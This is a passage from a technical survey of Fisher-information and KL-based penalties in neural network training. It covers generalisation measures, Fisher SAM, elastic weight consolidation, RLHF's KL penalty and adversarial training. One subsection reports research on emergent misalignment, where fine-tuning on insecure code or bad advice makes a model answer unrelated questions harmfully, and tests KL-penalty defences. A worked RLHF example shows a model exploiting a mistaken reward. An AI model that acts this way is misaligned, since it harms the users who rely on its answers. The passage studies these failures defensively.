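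Depth accounts for much of the norm's poor score. Deeper networks usually generalised better but usually had a larger norm, so the norm scored −0.55 for depth, against 0.93 for the path norm. The factor (L + 1)² probably contributes, since it grows about 13-fold from the shallowest networks to the deepest. The formula that Jiang and colleagues print also multiplies θᵀFθ by a depth factor, although θᵀFθ already contains that factor by the identity above. If their code did the same, the norm may deserve a better score for depth. Averaged over the other six settings, the norm scored 0.27 on CIFAR-10, against 0.21 for the path norm and 0.46 for relative sharpness. On SVHN the same average was 0.13, below the path norm's 0.18. The norm is therefore somewhat predictive of generalisation, but less so than relative sharpness.

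Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that averages like these hide failures. They trained networks with 1,000 combinations of settings, ten times each, and compared pairs of combinations that differed in one setting. Each of their 24 measures always predicted the wrong direction for at least one pair. The 24 include the path norm and relative flatness measures, but not the Fisher–Rao norm. When depth changed on CIFAR-10, none of them did much better than chance on average, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found several that did well. Most of the networks in the earlier study used dropout and none of the later ones did, so a measure's score may depend heavily on which networks are compared.

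Single measures have also proved unreliable in more recent work. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that a small change in the learning rate, or a switch between variants of SGD, could reverse the trend of the path norm as the training set grows, while hardly affecting the network's performance. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, found that well-chosen pairs of one sharpness measure and one complexity measure explained generalisation well in a range of settings, though not all.

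*Flatness After All?* (2025) comes closest to a new test of a Fisher measure. It reports a τ of 0.28 between the trace of the Fisher matrix and the generalisation gap, for small networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. That is higher than the Fisher–Rao norm's score in the 2019 study, but the two studies used different networks, and the trace is not invariant to rescaling. For the two-weight unit, it rises from 2 to 100.01, as the Hessian's trace does.

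### Sharpness in Fisher units

Sharpness can be made invariant to changes of coordinates by measuring the curvature of the loss relative to the Fisher matrix. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) defines sharpness as the trace of F⁻¹H, where F is the Fisher matrix and H is the Hessian of the loss. At a minimum, F and H transform in the same way, so the changes cancel in the trace.

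For squared loss, however, this measure has the same value at every exact fit. At such a fit, the Hessian H equals the sample Fisher matrix F, so F⁻¹H is the identity and its trace is the number of weights. For classifiers, H and F can differ, and Ahmed and colleagues report that their measure tracked generalisation better than the trace of H on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

These experiments use only the diagonals of the matrices and add damping, so the measure is only approximately invariant. For the two-weight unit at an exact fit, a damping of 0.01 would give a measure of 1.98 at (1, 1) and 1.50 at (10, 0.1).

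Ahmed and colleagues also offer a proof that SGD prefers minima that are flat in this sense, but its assumptions contradict each other. They assume that the training loss is zero at every minimum, that F is positive definite there, and that the covariance of the gradient noise is proportional to F. But if the loss is zero on every example, every example's gradient is zero too, so there is no noise and F would have to be zero.

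Larger tests of other invariant sharpness measures have been discouraging. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko et al., 2023) tested several of them on networks trained from scratch on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and on pretrained image and language models fine-tuned for new tasks. Sharpness didn't correlate well with generalisation. It correlated with training settings such as the learning rate, which helped generalisation in some set-ups and hurt it in others. In several cases, sharper minima generalised better to data from a different source than the training data. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) found no significant correlation for relative flatness, another invariant measure.

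### Why a correlation isn't enough

Even a strong correlation between a measure and test error across trained networks wouldn't show that penalising the measure helps, because a training setting can affect both. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a measure that records only a network's depth. On their CIFAR-10 networks it would have a τ of 0.36, almost as high as the path norm's, although its Ψ would be only 0.11. Adding this measure to the loss would do nothing, since training doesn't change the depth.

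Dziugaite and colleagues give the case of a support vector machine, which finds the shortest weight vector that separates two classes by a fixed margin. A theorem bounds its error in terms of that vector's length, but halving the vector after training changes no predicted class and so leaves the error the same. The length reflects how hard the data were to separate, and shrinking the vector afterwards doesn't make them easier to separate. The Fisher–Rao norm of a classifier has the same weakness, as the example of the 22% increase in the weights shows.

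Testing whether a penalty works requires training with and without it, but most of the results above come from experiments that varied the data or the training settings and recorded the measure. Among the studies covered so far, the comparison of weight decay with an L2 penalty under K-FAC comes closest to intervening on the Fisher–Rao norm, and its penalty was only approximate. A penalty's failure is also not conclusive evidence against the measure. Jiang and colleagues point out that a penalty may fail because it makes the loss harder to minimise, or because the optimiser already has the same effect without it.

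### Fisher SAM

The most direct way to intervene on Fisher-based sharpness is to use a variant of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a fixed distance γ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This takes about twice as much computation as SGD and favours weights around which the loss stays low.

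SAM measures distance between weights, so rescaling the weights affects it. If the two-weight unit outputs 1, the target is 2 and γ = 0.1, SAM's test move lowers the output to 0.86 from the weights (1, 1), but to almost 0 from (10, 0.1). *Fisher SAM* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces the fixed distance with the condition εᵀFε ≤ γ², where ε is the move. The move is then proportional to F⁻¹∇ℓ, the natural gradient direction, and the output falls to about 0.90 from either starting point.

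Kim and colleagues compared the methods on eight image classifiers. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-100, in percent. SGD ran for twice as many epochs as the other two methods, to match their computation.

| Network | SGD | SAM | Fisher SAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet-121 | 71.26 | 72.83 | 73.15 |
| ResNet-20 | 68.24 | 68.61 | 69.04 |
| ResNet-56 | 75.52 | 76.44 | 76.86 |
| VGG-19 | 73.45 | 77.25 | 77.86 |
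| ResNeXt-29 | 79.36 | 82.63 | 82.92 |
| WideResNet-28-2 | 78.85 | 79.87 | 80.22 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 83.47 | 85.60 | 85.60 |
| PyramidNet-272 | 83.46 | 85.19 | 86.93 |

On average, SAM improved on SGD by 1.9 points, and Fisher SAM improved on SAM by 0.5. After three extra epochs of training on ImageNet, a pretrained vision transformer reached 82.17% with Fisher SAM and 81.99% with SAM.

These gains are weak evidence for the Fisher metric because the method as implemented hardly uses it. Kim and colleagues replace F with the square of each weight's batch-averaged gradient, f, and multiply that weight's gradient by 1/(1 + ηf), where η is usually 1. In a network with a million weights and a gradient of length 1, the average f is one in a million, so the factor is almost exactly 1 for most weights. The method is then nearly the same as SAM, except for any weights with unusually large gradients.

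Differences in tuning could explain much of the remaining gain. Kim and colleagues tuned γ and η for Fisher SAM but used published settings for SAM. The biggest gain, 1.74 points on PyramidNet, came with a γ ten times as large as SAM's.

Their test with wrong training labels shows roughly how much two nearly identical methods can differ. Both methods used γ = 0.1, and η was only 0.001, which nearly removes the Fisher term. With 20% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels corrupted, Fisher SAM's accuracy ranged from 0.09 points below SAM's to 0.41 above it. Most of the gains in the table are about this size. Both methods beat SGD by 5 to 9 points in this test, so the robustness to wrong labels comes from SAM rather than the Fisher geometry.

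Kim and colleagues prove a generalisation bound for Fisher SAM, but its last term grows with the square root of the ratio of weights to examples, as in the bound for ordinary SAM. The bound therefore can't explain why a network with more weights than examples generalises, or show which version of SAM is better. *Navigating Potholes with Geometry-Aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) describes Fisher SAM as a special case of a method that accepts any Riemannian metric, and *Monge SAM* (2025) derives an invariant version from the geometry of the loss, which also works for models that don't predict probabilities. A fair test of the Fisher metric would compare these versions with the same tuning effort and a closer approximation to F.

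## Penalties that keep a model close to an earlier one

Fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing model on new data, often destroys some of the model's old abilities. This problem is known as catastrophic forgetting. One remedy, following the Fisher–Rao principle, is to penalise distance from the original model. The reference θ₀ is then the original trained model and stays fixed, whereas the natural gradient's reference moves at every step.

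Such a penalty can preserve performance on the old task, and it can improve generalisation on the new task when new data are scarce. It may do one without the other, so each effect needs its own evidence.

### Three measures of departure

| Penalty | Formula | What it needs from the old task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2-SP | ½λ Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)² | The old weights |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | ½λ Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)² | The old weights and one Fisher value per weight |
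| KL to the reference | λ times the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, averaged over some inputs | The old model, which must run alongside the new one |

L2-SP is an L2 penalty that pulls the weights toward their values at the starting point (SP) of fine-tuning instead of toward zero. EWC multiplies each weight's squared change by Fᵢ, that weight's diagonal entry in the Fisher matrix, so the same change is penalised more in weights that strongly affect the old predictions.

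Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derive EWC from Bayes' rule. If a network learns first from a dataset A and then from an independent dataset B, the probability of the weights given both is

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant

Here log p(B | θ) is minus the loss on the new task, and p(θ | A) contains everything the old data imply about the weights. Nobody can compute p(θ | A) exactly for a large network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues replace it with a normal distribution centred on θ₀, which is called a Laplace approximation. Its inverse covariance is the curvature of the old loss, which at a good fit is about N·F for N old examples. Finding the most probable weights then means minimising

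loss on B + ½ N δᵀFδ, where δ = θ − θ₀

EWC keeps only the diagonal of F and replaces N with an adjustable strength λ.

The KL divergence leads to the same penalty. For a small change δ, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions, averaged over old-task inputs, is about ½ δᵀFδ. EWC is therefore a stand-in for a limit on how much the old predictions may change, with four approximations:

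- *Local.* The quadratic is accurate only near θ₀.
- *Diagonal.* It ignores every interaction between weights.
- *Type of Fisher matrix.* Many implementations use the empirical Fisher, which can be far from the true one.
- *Data.* The average covers only the old training inputs, or a sample of them.

### Two weights, worked through

Suppose the old task has its optimum at (0, 0) and Fisher values of 100 and 1, with no interaction between the two weights. The new task has its optimum at (1, 1), and its loss is ½(a − 1)² + ½(b − 1)². With λ = 1, EWC minimises

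½(a − 1)² + ½(b − 1)² + ½(100a² + b²)

The solution is a = 1/101 and b = 1/2. The table compares it with the solution under a Euclidean penalty whose strength gives the same loss on the new task.

| Penalty | Final weights | KL on the old task | Loss on the new task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (1, 1) | 50.5 | 0 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | (0.0099, 0.5) | 0.13 | 0.615 |
| L2-SP, λ = 3.64 | (0.216, 0.216) | 2.35 | 0.615 |

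At the same new-task loss, L2-SP's old-task KL is 18 times EWC's. L2-SP would match EWC's old-task KL of 0.13 only at a new-task loss of 0.90, close to the loss of 1 without any learning on the new task.

EWC is the best possible method here because the old-task KL is exactly the quadratic that it penalises. It gains its advantage by shifting change to the weight that the old task hardly uses. If the new task's optimum were (1, 0), only the important weight would need to change, and the two penalties would give the same trade-offs between old and new performance. They would also do so if the two Fisher values were equal.

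A KL penalty can lose this advantage if it is computed on the new task's inputs. Developers usually compute it this way because old-task data are often unavailable during fine-tuning. If the new task's Fisher matrix equals its curvature, which is 1 in each direction, this penalty is ½λ(a² + b²), the same as L2-SP. It follows the Fisher geometry of the new inputs, but it protects the old task no better than Euclidean distance does.

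### What the approximations lose

The diagonal approximation fails when the effects of changing different weights cancel or reinforce each other. Suppose the earlier model multiplies its input by a and then by b, with a = b = 1, an input of 1 and unit noise. Raising a by 0.1 and lowering b by 0.1 changes the output from 1 to 0.99, a KL divergence of 0.00005, but the EWC penalty with λ = 1 is 0.01, which is 200 times too large. Raising both by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.022, but the EWC penalty is still 0.01.

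Even so, the diagonal gives EWC one advantage over L2-SP, because rescaling individual weights doesn't change the EWC penalty. At the equivalent weights (10, 0.1), raising both by 10% still gives an EWC penalty of 0.01, while the L2-SP penalty rises from 0.01 to 0.5. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) replaces the diagonal with a matrix built from a single direction, which can capture interactions between weights.

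The quadratic approximation fails for confident predictions because the Fisher information of their log-odds is close to zero. If fine-tuning reduces a probability from 0.999 to 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.69, but the approximation gives only 0.024. EWC therefore does little to protect the predictions the old model was most certain about.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found signs of this problem when they trained an agent on one Atari game and then added random noise to its weights. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values did less harm than noise spread evenly over all weights, so the diagonal contains useful information. But noise restricted to weights that supposedly had no effect on the output did as much harm as the noise concentrated on low-Fisher weights. They concluded that their method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant.

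With three or more tasks, adding a separate penalty for each earlier task causes a further error, because it counts older tasks more than once. Suppose tasks A and B each have a Fisher value of 1, with optima at 0 and 1. After learning both, the weight is at ½, and the correct penalty for a third task is centred there. Adding a penalty centred on A's solution, 0, to one centred on the later solution, ½, moves the centre to ¼, even though the solution at ½ already includes the pull towards A. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) avoids this by using Ferenc Huszár's correction, which keeps a single penalty for all previous tasks.

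### How implementations compute the Fisher values

Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not describe how they computed F, though *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) reports that they used the true Fisher, with labels drawn from the model. Later researchers computed it in different ways, and van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five of these on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each. The table gives each version's average accuracy over all tasks after learning the last one, using its best penalty strength and 30 runs.

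| How the Fisher diagonal was computed | Accuracy | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All classes, weighted by the model's probabilities | 84.9% | 972 s |
| The same, on only 500 inputs | 84.6% | 668 s |
| One label per input, drawn from the model | 83.8% | 817 s |
| Training labels (empirical Fisher) | 83.3% | 817 s |
| Training labels, squaring the gradient of a whole batch | 83.4% | 667 s |
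| No penalty | 69.5% | 627 s |

Every version of EWC beat training without a penalty by about 14 points or more, and the differences between versions were much smaller. The exact computation beat the empirical Fisher by 1.6 points, but each average has a standard error of about 0.7, so the gap is at best weak evidence of a real difference. On a similar split of MNIST, all five versions scored about 99%, against 85% without a penalty.

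The version in the second-to-last row is probably the most common, because popular software libraries use it. It adds up the gradients of a batch before squaring them, so opposite gradients cancel. Two examples with gradients of +1 and −1 have an average squared gradient of 1, but the square of their sum is 0. On MNIST, this version needed a strength λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version did. A λ from one paper therefore can't be compared with a λ from another unless both compute F in the same way.

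The empirical Fisher also nearly vanishes once a network fits its training data. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) computed F at epoch 10, before the model had converged, because F from a fully trained model made the EWC penalty only about a ten-thousandth of the data loss. For squared error, drawing labels from the model would have avoided the problem, since this estimates the true Fisher, which doesn't depend on how well the model fits. Another shortcut reuses Adam's running average of squared gradients, which training already computes. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) found that neither this average nor the Fisher was consistently better for EWC.

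### Does Fisher weighting protect the old task better?

Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on three tasks in turn, each using the MNIST digits with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed way. With plain gradient descent, the network forgot the earlier tasks. With a Euclidean penalty, it retained the first task better but couldn't learn the next one properly. With EWC, it retained the earlier tasks and learned the new ones. On sequences of ten Atari games, where a score of 10 means at least human level on all of them, plain training never exceeded 1. With EWC, the network learned several games but scored lower than a separate network for each game would have.

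Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed the ranking on shuffled digits but not the original accuracy. Their comparison is somewhat confounded because the EWC runs did not use momentum and the others did. In a ten-task test without the Euclidean penalty, EWC was clearly better than plain training on the first shuffled task, but not clearly so on all tasks together.

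Loke and colleagues used λ = 10,000 or 20,000 for EWC, and found that training sometimes diverged if λ was too large. In the two-weight example, gradient descent needs a step size below 2 without a penalty and below 2/101 with EWC, because the penalty makes the loss much steeper in one direction. The Bayesian derivation gives a much smaller λ. If the new-task loss is an average over examples, λ should be the number of old examples divided by the number of new ones, which is about 1 for tasks of equal size. One possible reason for the difference is that the Fisher values of a confident network are too small to protect its predictions without a large λ.

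In *Evaluating the Impact of Task Granularity on Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Alyamac, Janmeda and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 to tell vehicles from reptiles and then to name ten specific kinds, or in the reverse order. L2-SP and EWC gave similar combinations of old and new performance. EWC was less sensitive to λ, which Alyamac and colleagues attribute to Fisher weighting. But they used the empirical Fisher of a trained network, which can be very small, and no λ above 10. The penalty may therefore have been too weak to have any effect, which would also explain the insensitivity. The results come from a single random seed.

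*GAIN* (2026) shows the trade-off on language models with a sweep over λ, in which GPT-2 Large learned a series of text domains through LoRA. Both columns give percentage changes, and lower is better.

| Strength λ | Change on the new domain | Forgetting of earlier domains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −24.3% | +11.7% |
| 1,000 | −24.1% | +3.3% |
| 10,000 | −21.5% | −5.3% |
| 100,000 | −14.7% | −11.7% |

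At λ = 1,000, EWC removed most of the forgetting with almost no loss of performance on the new domain, which suggests that the model learned the new domain using weights that mattered little for the old ones. At λ = 100,000, the model learned much less. *From Weights to Features* (2026) points out that a method can reduce forgetting simply by learning less, so a retention score means little without the score on the new task. Neither the GPT-2 sweep nor van de Ven's experiments included a Euclidean penalty, so they support EWC over no penalty but can't show how much of the benefit comes from the Fisher values.

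### Does it help on the new task?

*Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (Li, Grandvalet and Davoine, 2018) has the most useful comparison, because it measures both learning of the new task and forgetting of the old one. The researchers fine-tuned networks trained on ImageNet, or on the scene photographs of Places 365, on smaller datasets. The Fisher penalty used the true Fisher diagonal, computed on the original data. Each cell gives the accuracy on the new task, followed by the percentage points of accuracy lost on the old one.

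| New task | Decay towards zero | L2-SP | L2-SP with Fisher weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indoor scenes | 79.6, lost 24.1 | 84.2, lost 5.3 | 84.0, lost 4.9 |
| Dog breeds | 81.4, lost 14.1 | 85.1, lost 4.7 | 85.1, lost 4.2 |
| Caltech objects, 30 images per class | 81.5, lost 15.4 | 83.5, lost 4.2 | 83.3, lost 3.6 |
| Caltech objects, 60 images per class | 85.3, lost 16.9 | 86.4, lost 3.6 | 86.0, lost 3.2 |

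Penalising distance from the pretrained weights instead of from zero raised accuracy on the new task by 1.1 to 4.6 points and prevented most of the forgetting. Adding Fisher weighting did not improve accuracy on the new task further, and it reduced the accuracy lost on the old task by only about half a point. Chentsov's theorem determines the metric but not the reference model, and in this experiment the choice of reference had a much larger effect than the metric.

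Li and colleagues had expected the Fisher version to do better. They suggest that a metric based on the old task is less relevant when only the new task matters, and they recommend plain L2-SP because it is simpler. The small gain in retention may simply reflect a stronger penalty, since the Fisher version was slightly worse on the new task on three of the four datasets.

*An Information-Geometric Distance on the Space of Tasks* (Gao and Chaudhari, 2020) gives more support to the geometry itself. Gao and Chaudhari gradually transform one image dataset into another while training a network on the changing data, and add up √(2 KL) between successive versions of the network. For small steps, this sum approximates the Fisher–Rao length of the path. For the coin that goes from 0.5 to 0.999, one big step would give 2.35, while many small ones approach the true distance of 1.51. The length of the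 shortest path their algorithm finds correlates strongly with the difficulty of fine-tuning from one dataset to the other. They also argue from theory that a shorter path keeps the generalisation gap small along the way. They did not train with the length as a penalty, so a long path may only be a result of the task's difficulty, not a cause of it.

### KL divergence and forgetting in language models

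Developers mainly adapt language models through supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce given answers, or reinforcement learning, where it generates its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of models with each method on mathematics, science questions and tool use. At the same performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning forgot much less, even without an explicit penalty for moving away from the original model.

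To find out why, they built a small version of the problem. They trained a network to recognise both digits and items of clothing, then trained it only on whether a digit was even or odd. Any even digit counted as a right answer for an even image, so many different predictions were equally correct. They then checked how well various measures of change predicted the loss of accuracy on clothing, using R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve explains.

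| Measure of change | R² |
| --- | --- |
| KL on new-task inputs, averaging over the original model | 0.96 |
| KL on new-task inputs, averaging over the fine-tuned model | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between predictions | 0.80 |
| Fisher-weighted squared weight change | 0.58 |
| Largest singular value of the weight change | 0.58 |
| Squared change in internal activations | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

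KL predicted forgetting well, though its R² was lower in the language models, at 0.71. The Fisher-weighted distance, which is the EWC penalty, did no better than a measure that ignores the Fisher matrix. This is surprising because the Fisher values came from old-task inputs, while KL was computed only on the new task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, also calls it surprising that KL on new-task data predicts the performance drop on past tasks. The result supports measuring distance between predictions rather than between weights, and suggests that EWC's approximations work poorly when a network's weights change a lot.

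Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a network on the set of fully correct labels closest in KL divergence to the original model. The network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning.

For example, suppose any even digit counts as correct for an image of a 4, and the original model gives "4" a probability of 0.4, "8" a probability of 0.1, and odd digits the remaining 0.5. The closest fully correct prediction keeps the ratio between the two right answers, giving 0.8 to "4" and 0.2 to "8". Its KL divergence from the original, averaged over the new prediction, is 0.69, compared with 2.30 for a label that is always "8". The same prediction is also closest in Fisher–Rao distance, at 1.57 compared with 2.50 for the "8" label. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient reinforcement learning converges to this closest solution.

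However, the theorem and the forgetting law use opposite directions of KL, which agree only while the models stay close. The best predictor of forgetting averages over the original model. In this example, that KL is infinite for any fully correct prediction, because the original gave half its probability to wrong answers.

### The explicit KL penalty in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to maximise a reward learned from people's judgements. Its usual objective subtracts a KL penalty:

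average reward − β · KL(π, π₀)

where π is the model in training and π₀ the original. The answer probabilities that maximise this are proportional to π₀ · exp(reward/β), so the penalty preserves the original model's preferences among answers with equal rewards.

The main reason for the penalty is that a learned reward is unreliable far from familiar answers. Suppose an ordinary good answer has a probability of 0.5 under π₀ and a reward of 1, while a strange answer has a probability of one in a million but a mistaken reward of 2. All other answers have a reward of 0. With β = 0.1, the optimal model gives the strange answer 4% of the time. With β = 0.05, it does so 99.9% of the time. Here the penalty protects against errors in the reward, which is a form of generalisation rather than retention.

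When the reward is reliable, the penalty may hardly matter. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, which was given a reward of 1 for verifiably correct answers and 0 for others. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points.

| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop on other tasks | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop on other tasks |
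| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

They then removed the KL penalty from GRPO. The balance between gains and forgetting stayed about the same, except for Llama models learning to follow instructions. The formula for the optimum helps explain why the penalty made so little difference. At their setting of β = 0.05, the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the penalty barely limits how far the model can move towards correct answers.

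Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to the model training on its own answers. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the model regenerated its training answers at the start of each epoch. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem, in which training on a model's own answers already leads to a nearby solution. But the link between KL and forgetting did not always hold in Chen and colleagues' experiments, so KL may not be the whole explanation.

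### A KL penalty against harmful side effects

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested whether a KL penalty towards the original model prevents this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four harmful datasets, with λ = 0.1 and the KL computed on the same training data. The table gives the percentage of answers that another language model rated as harmful.

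| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL | Questions like the training data, no penalty | Questions like the training data, KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty removed more than 90% of the harmful answers to general questions, but it also made the model learn less from the training data (last two columns). This is useful when the data are harmful, whereas a company that offers fine-tuning wants its customers' legitimate data to have their full effect. A penalty on the squared change in internal activations had almost no effect on either measure, although the researchers chose its strength from a limited search. They did not test L2-SP or EWC.

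Results on harmless tasks were mixed. The penalty helped the model generalise on a realistic new task, answering questions in Faroese, which the original model could not do. Fine-tuning gave a score of 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it, and repeated runs confirmed the improvement. In reinforcement learning on arithmetic, the penalty lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7% on 100 test questions.

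On an artificial task that swapped the meanings of arithmetic symbols, the penalty stopped the model from learning. On the three levels that changed the meanings, the model scored 0% to 1% with the penalty and 30% to 38% without it. The direction of the KL divergence may have mattered. If the average is over the original model, the total loss at λ = 0.1 is lowest when each required token has a probability of at least 0.91, however low its probability was under the original model. If the average is over the model in training, as the order of terms in the paper's formula suggests, that probability falls to 0.69 for a token to which the original model gave a probability of one in a million. For an answer with ten such tokens, the chance of getting all of them right is 39% with the first average and 2% with the second.

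Mixing in about 5% of extra safe examples, selected automatically, was the best overall defence. It reduced general misalignment to between 0.3% and 1.5% and still let the model learn the training data. Kaczér and colleagues also cite Soligo and others, who found that the KL defence is fragile because the misalignment generalises again after a little training without the penalty.

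## Penalties for robustness to altered inputs and wrong labels

The penalties in the previous section compared two models on the same input. A penalty can also compare one model's predictions on two versions of an input, a clean one and one altered to cause a mistake. The prediction on the clean input is then the reference, and it changes as the model trains. The Fisher–Rao distance suits this use well because it has an exact formula for two predictions and doesn't require estimating a Fisher matrix for millions of weights.

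### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a model give the wrong answer. Small changes are enough because their effects add up across many input values. Suppose a linear classifier gives each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Shifting every value by 8/255 of its range, in the direction that makes the right answer less likely, lowers that answer's log-odds by 9.6. Its predicted probability falls from 99% to 0.6%, although the picture looks almost the same.

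The usual benchmark allows this change, up to 8/255 per colour value. Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. Most of the figures below use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

In adversarial training, the network trains on images altered by an attack. The attack changes each image in about ten small steps, each in the direction that most increases the loss, and keeps the total change within the allowed limit.

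TRADES, a method from 2019, separates the two goals. It minimises

loss on the clean input + β · KL(p(x), p(x′))

where p(x) is the prediction on the clean input and p(x′) the prediction on the altered one. The first term rewards correct answers and the second rewards consistent ones. A model that ignores its input has a second term of zero, so β has to balance the two. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, still uses β = 6, the value that the inventors of TRADES recommended for CIFAR-10.

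### FIRE replaces KL with the Fisher–Rao distance

Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, proposed FIRE, which changes only the penalty:

loss on the clean input + λ · d(p(x), p(x′))²

Here d is the arc length on the sphere of probabilities. For small changes, KL is about d²/2, so the two methods differ only in strength. When the attack changes the prediction a lot, they also differ in shape, because d² can't exceed π² and KL has no upper limit.

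Picot and colleagues first compared the penalties on a toy problem with two features and two normally distributed classes. The direction of a linear classifier's weights determines its accuracy both with and without an attack. The direction with the best clean accuracy scores 78.4% without an attack and 18.3% with one, while the most robust direction scores 60.8% and 30.9%. The best compromises lie between these two directions. Across many values of λ, training with FIRE produced the full range of these compromises, while training with TRADES missed a stretch that included the highest average of the two accuracies.

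The paper describes this as a proof, but it is a simulation with one randomly drawn problem, and the proposition the paper cites only bounds one error rate in terms of the other. The problem is also strange, because each class centre is 0.048 from the midpoint between the classes, while the attack can move an input by 0.1. Every classifier of this form therefore scores below 50% under attack. The best average accuracy any of them can reach is about 49%, which is lower than the 50% that always predicting the same class would score with or without an attack.

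### The gain on images

In the main experiments, Picot and colleagues trained the same network with each penalty, using λ = 12 for FIRE and β = 6 for TRADES. They chose λ = 12 because it gave about the same clean accuracy as TRADES on CIFAR-10, and they kept it for the other datasets. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over five runs, in percent.

| Dataset | Clean, TRADES | Clean, FIRE | Robust, TRADES | Robust, FIRE |
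| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99.27 ± 0.03 | 99.22 ± 0.02 | 94.27 ± 0.18 | 94.44 ± 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.84 ± 0.31 | 85.98 ± 0.09 | 50.47 ± 0.36 | 51.45 ± 0.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.62 ± 0.42 | 61.03 ± 0.21 | 25.89 ± 0.26 | 26.42 ± 0.21 |

The MNIST attack is stronger, at 0.3 of the range per pixel. The robust gain on CIFAR-10 is about three times the spread between runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain is about twice the spread on CIFAR-100 and about equal to it on MNIST.

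Training settings matter more than the penalty, however. In a second comparison in the same paper, TRADES with different settings reached 84.79% clean accuracy and 52.12% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, above FIRE's robust accuracy of 51.45%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists the original TRADES model at 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy. Picot and colleagues rank FIRE first by the average of clean and robust accuracy, but that average is 69.0% for the original TRADES model and 68.7% for FIRE.

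They also report that FIRE took 20% less training time, which they attribute to its formula having five operations instead of KL's six. That can't be the reason, because nearly all the computation in adversarial training goes into running the network. The time saving more likely comes from a difference in the code.

### Geometry or strength?

According to the formulas, λ = 12 is a much stronger penalty than β = 6. The table shows both penalties for a two-class model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on the clean input, as the attack lowers that probability. The "pull" is how strongly the penalty's gradient pushes the log-odds of the altered prediction back up.

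| Probability after the attack | Penalty, TRADES | Penalty, FIRE | Pull, TRADES | Pull, FIRE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 11.1 |
| 0.1 | 10.5 | 41.3 | 4.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.01 | 22.9 | 63.4 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| 0.0001 | 47.8 | 73.7 | 5.4 | 0.6 |

FIRE's gradient is more than four times as large where the attack partly succeeds, and close to zero where it succeeds completely. The penalty therefore does little to protect the most vulnerable inputs, which could free the network to protect the rest. This happens because d² is bounded, and any bounded penalty would have a similar effect.

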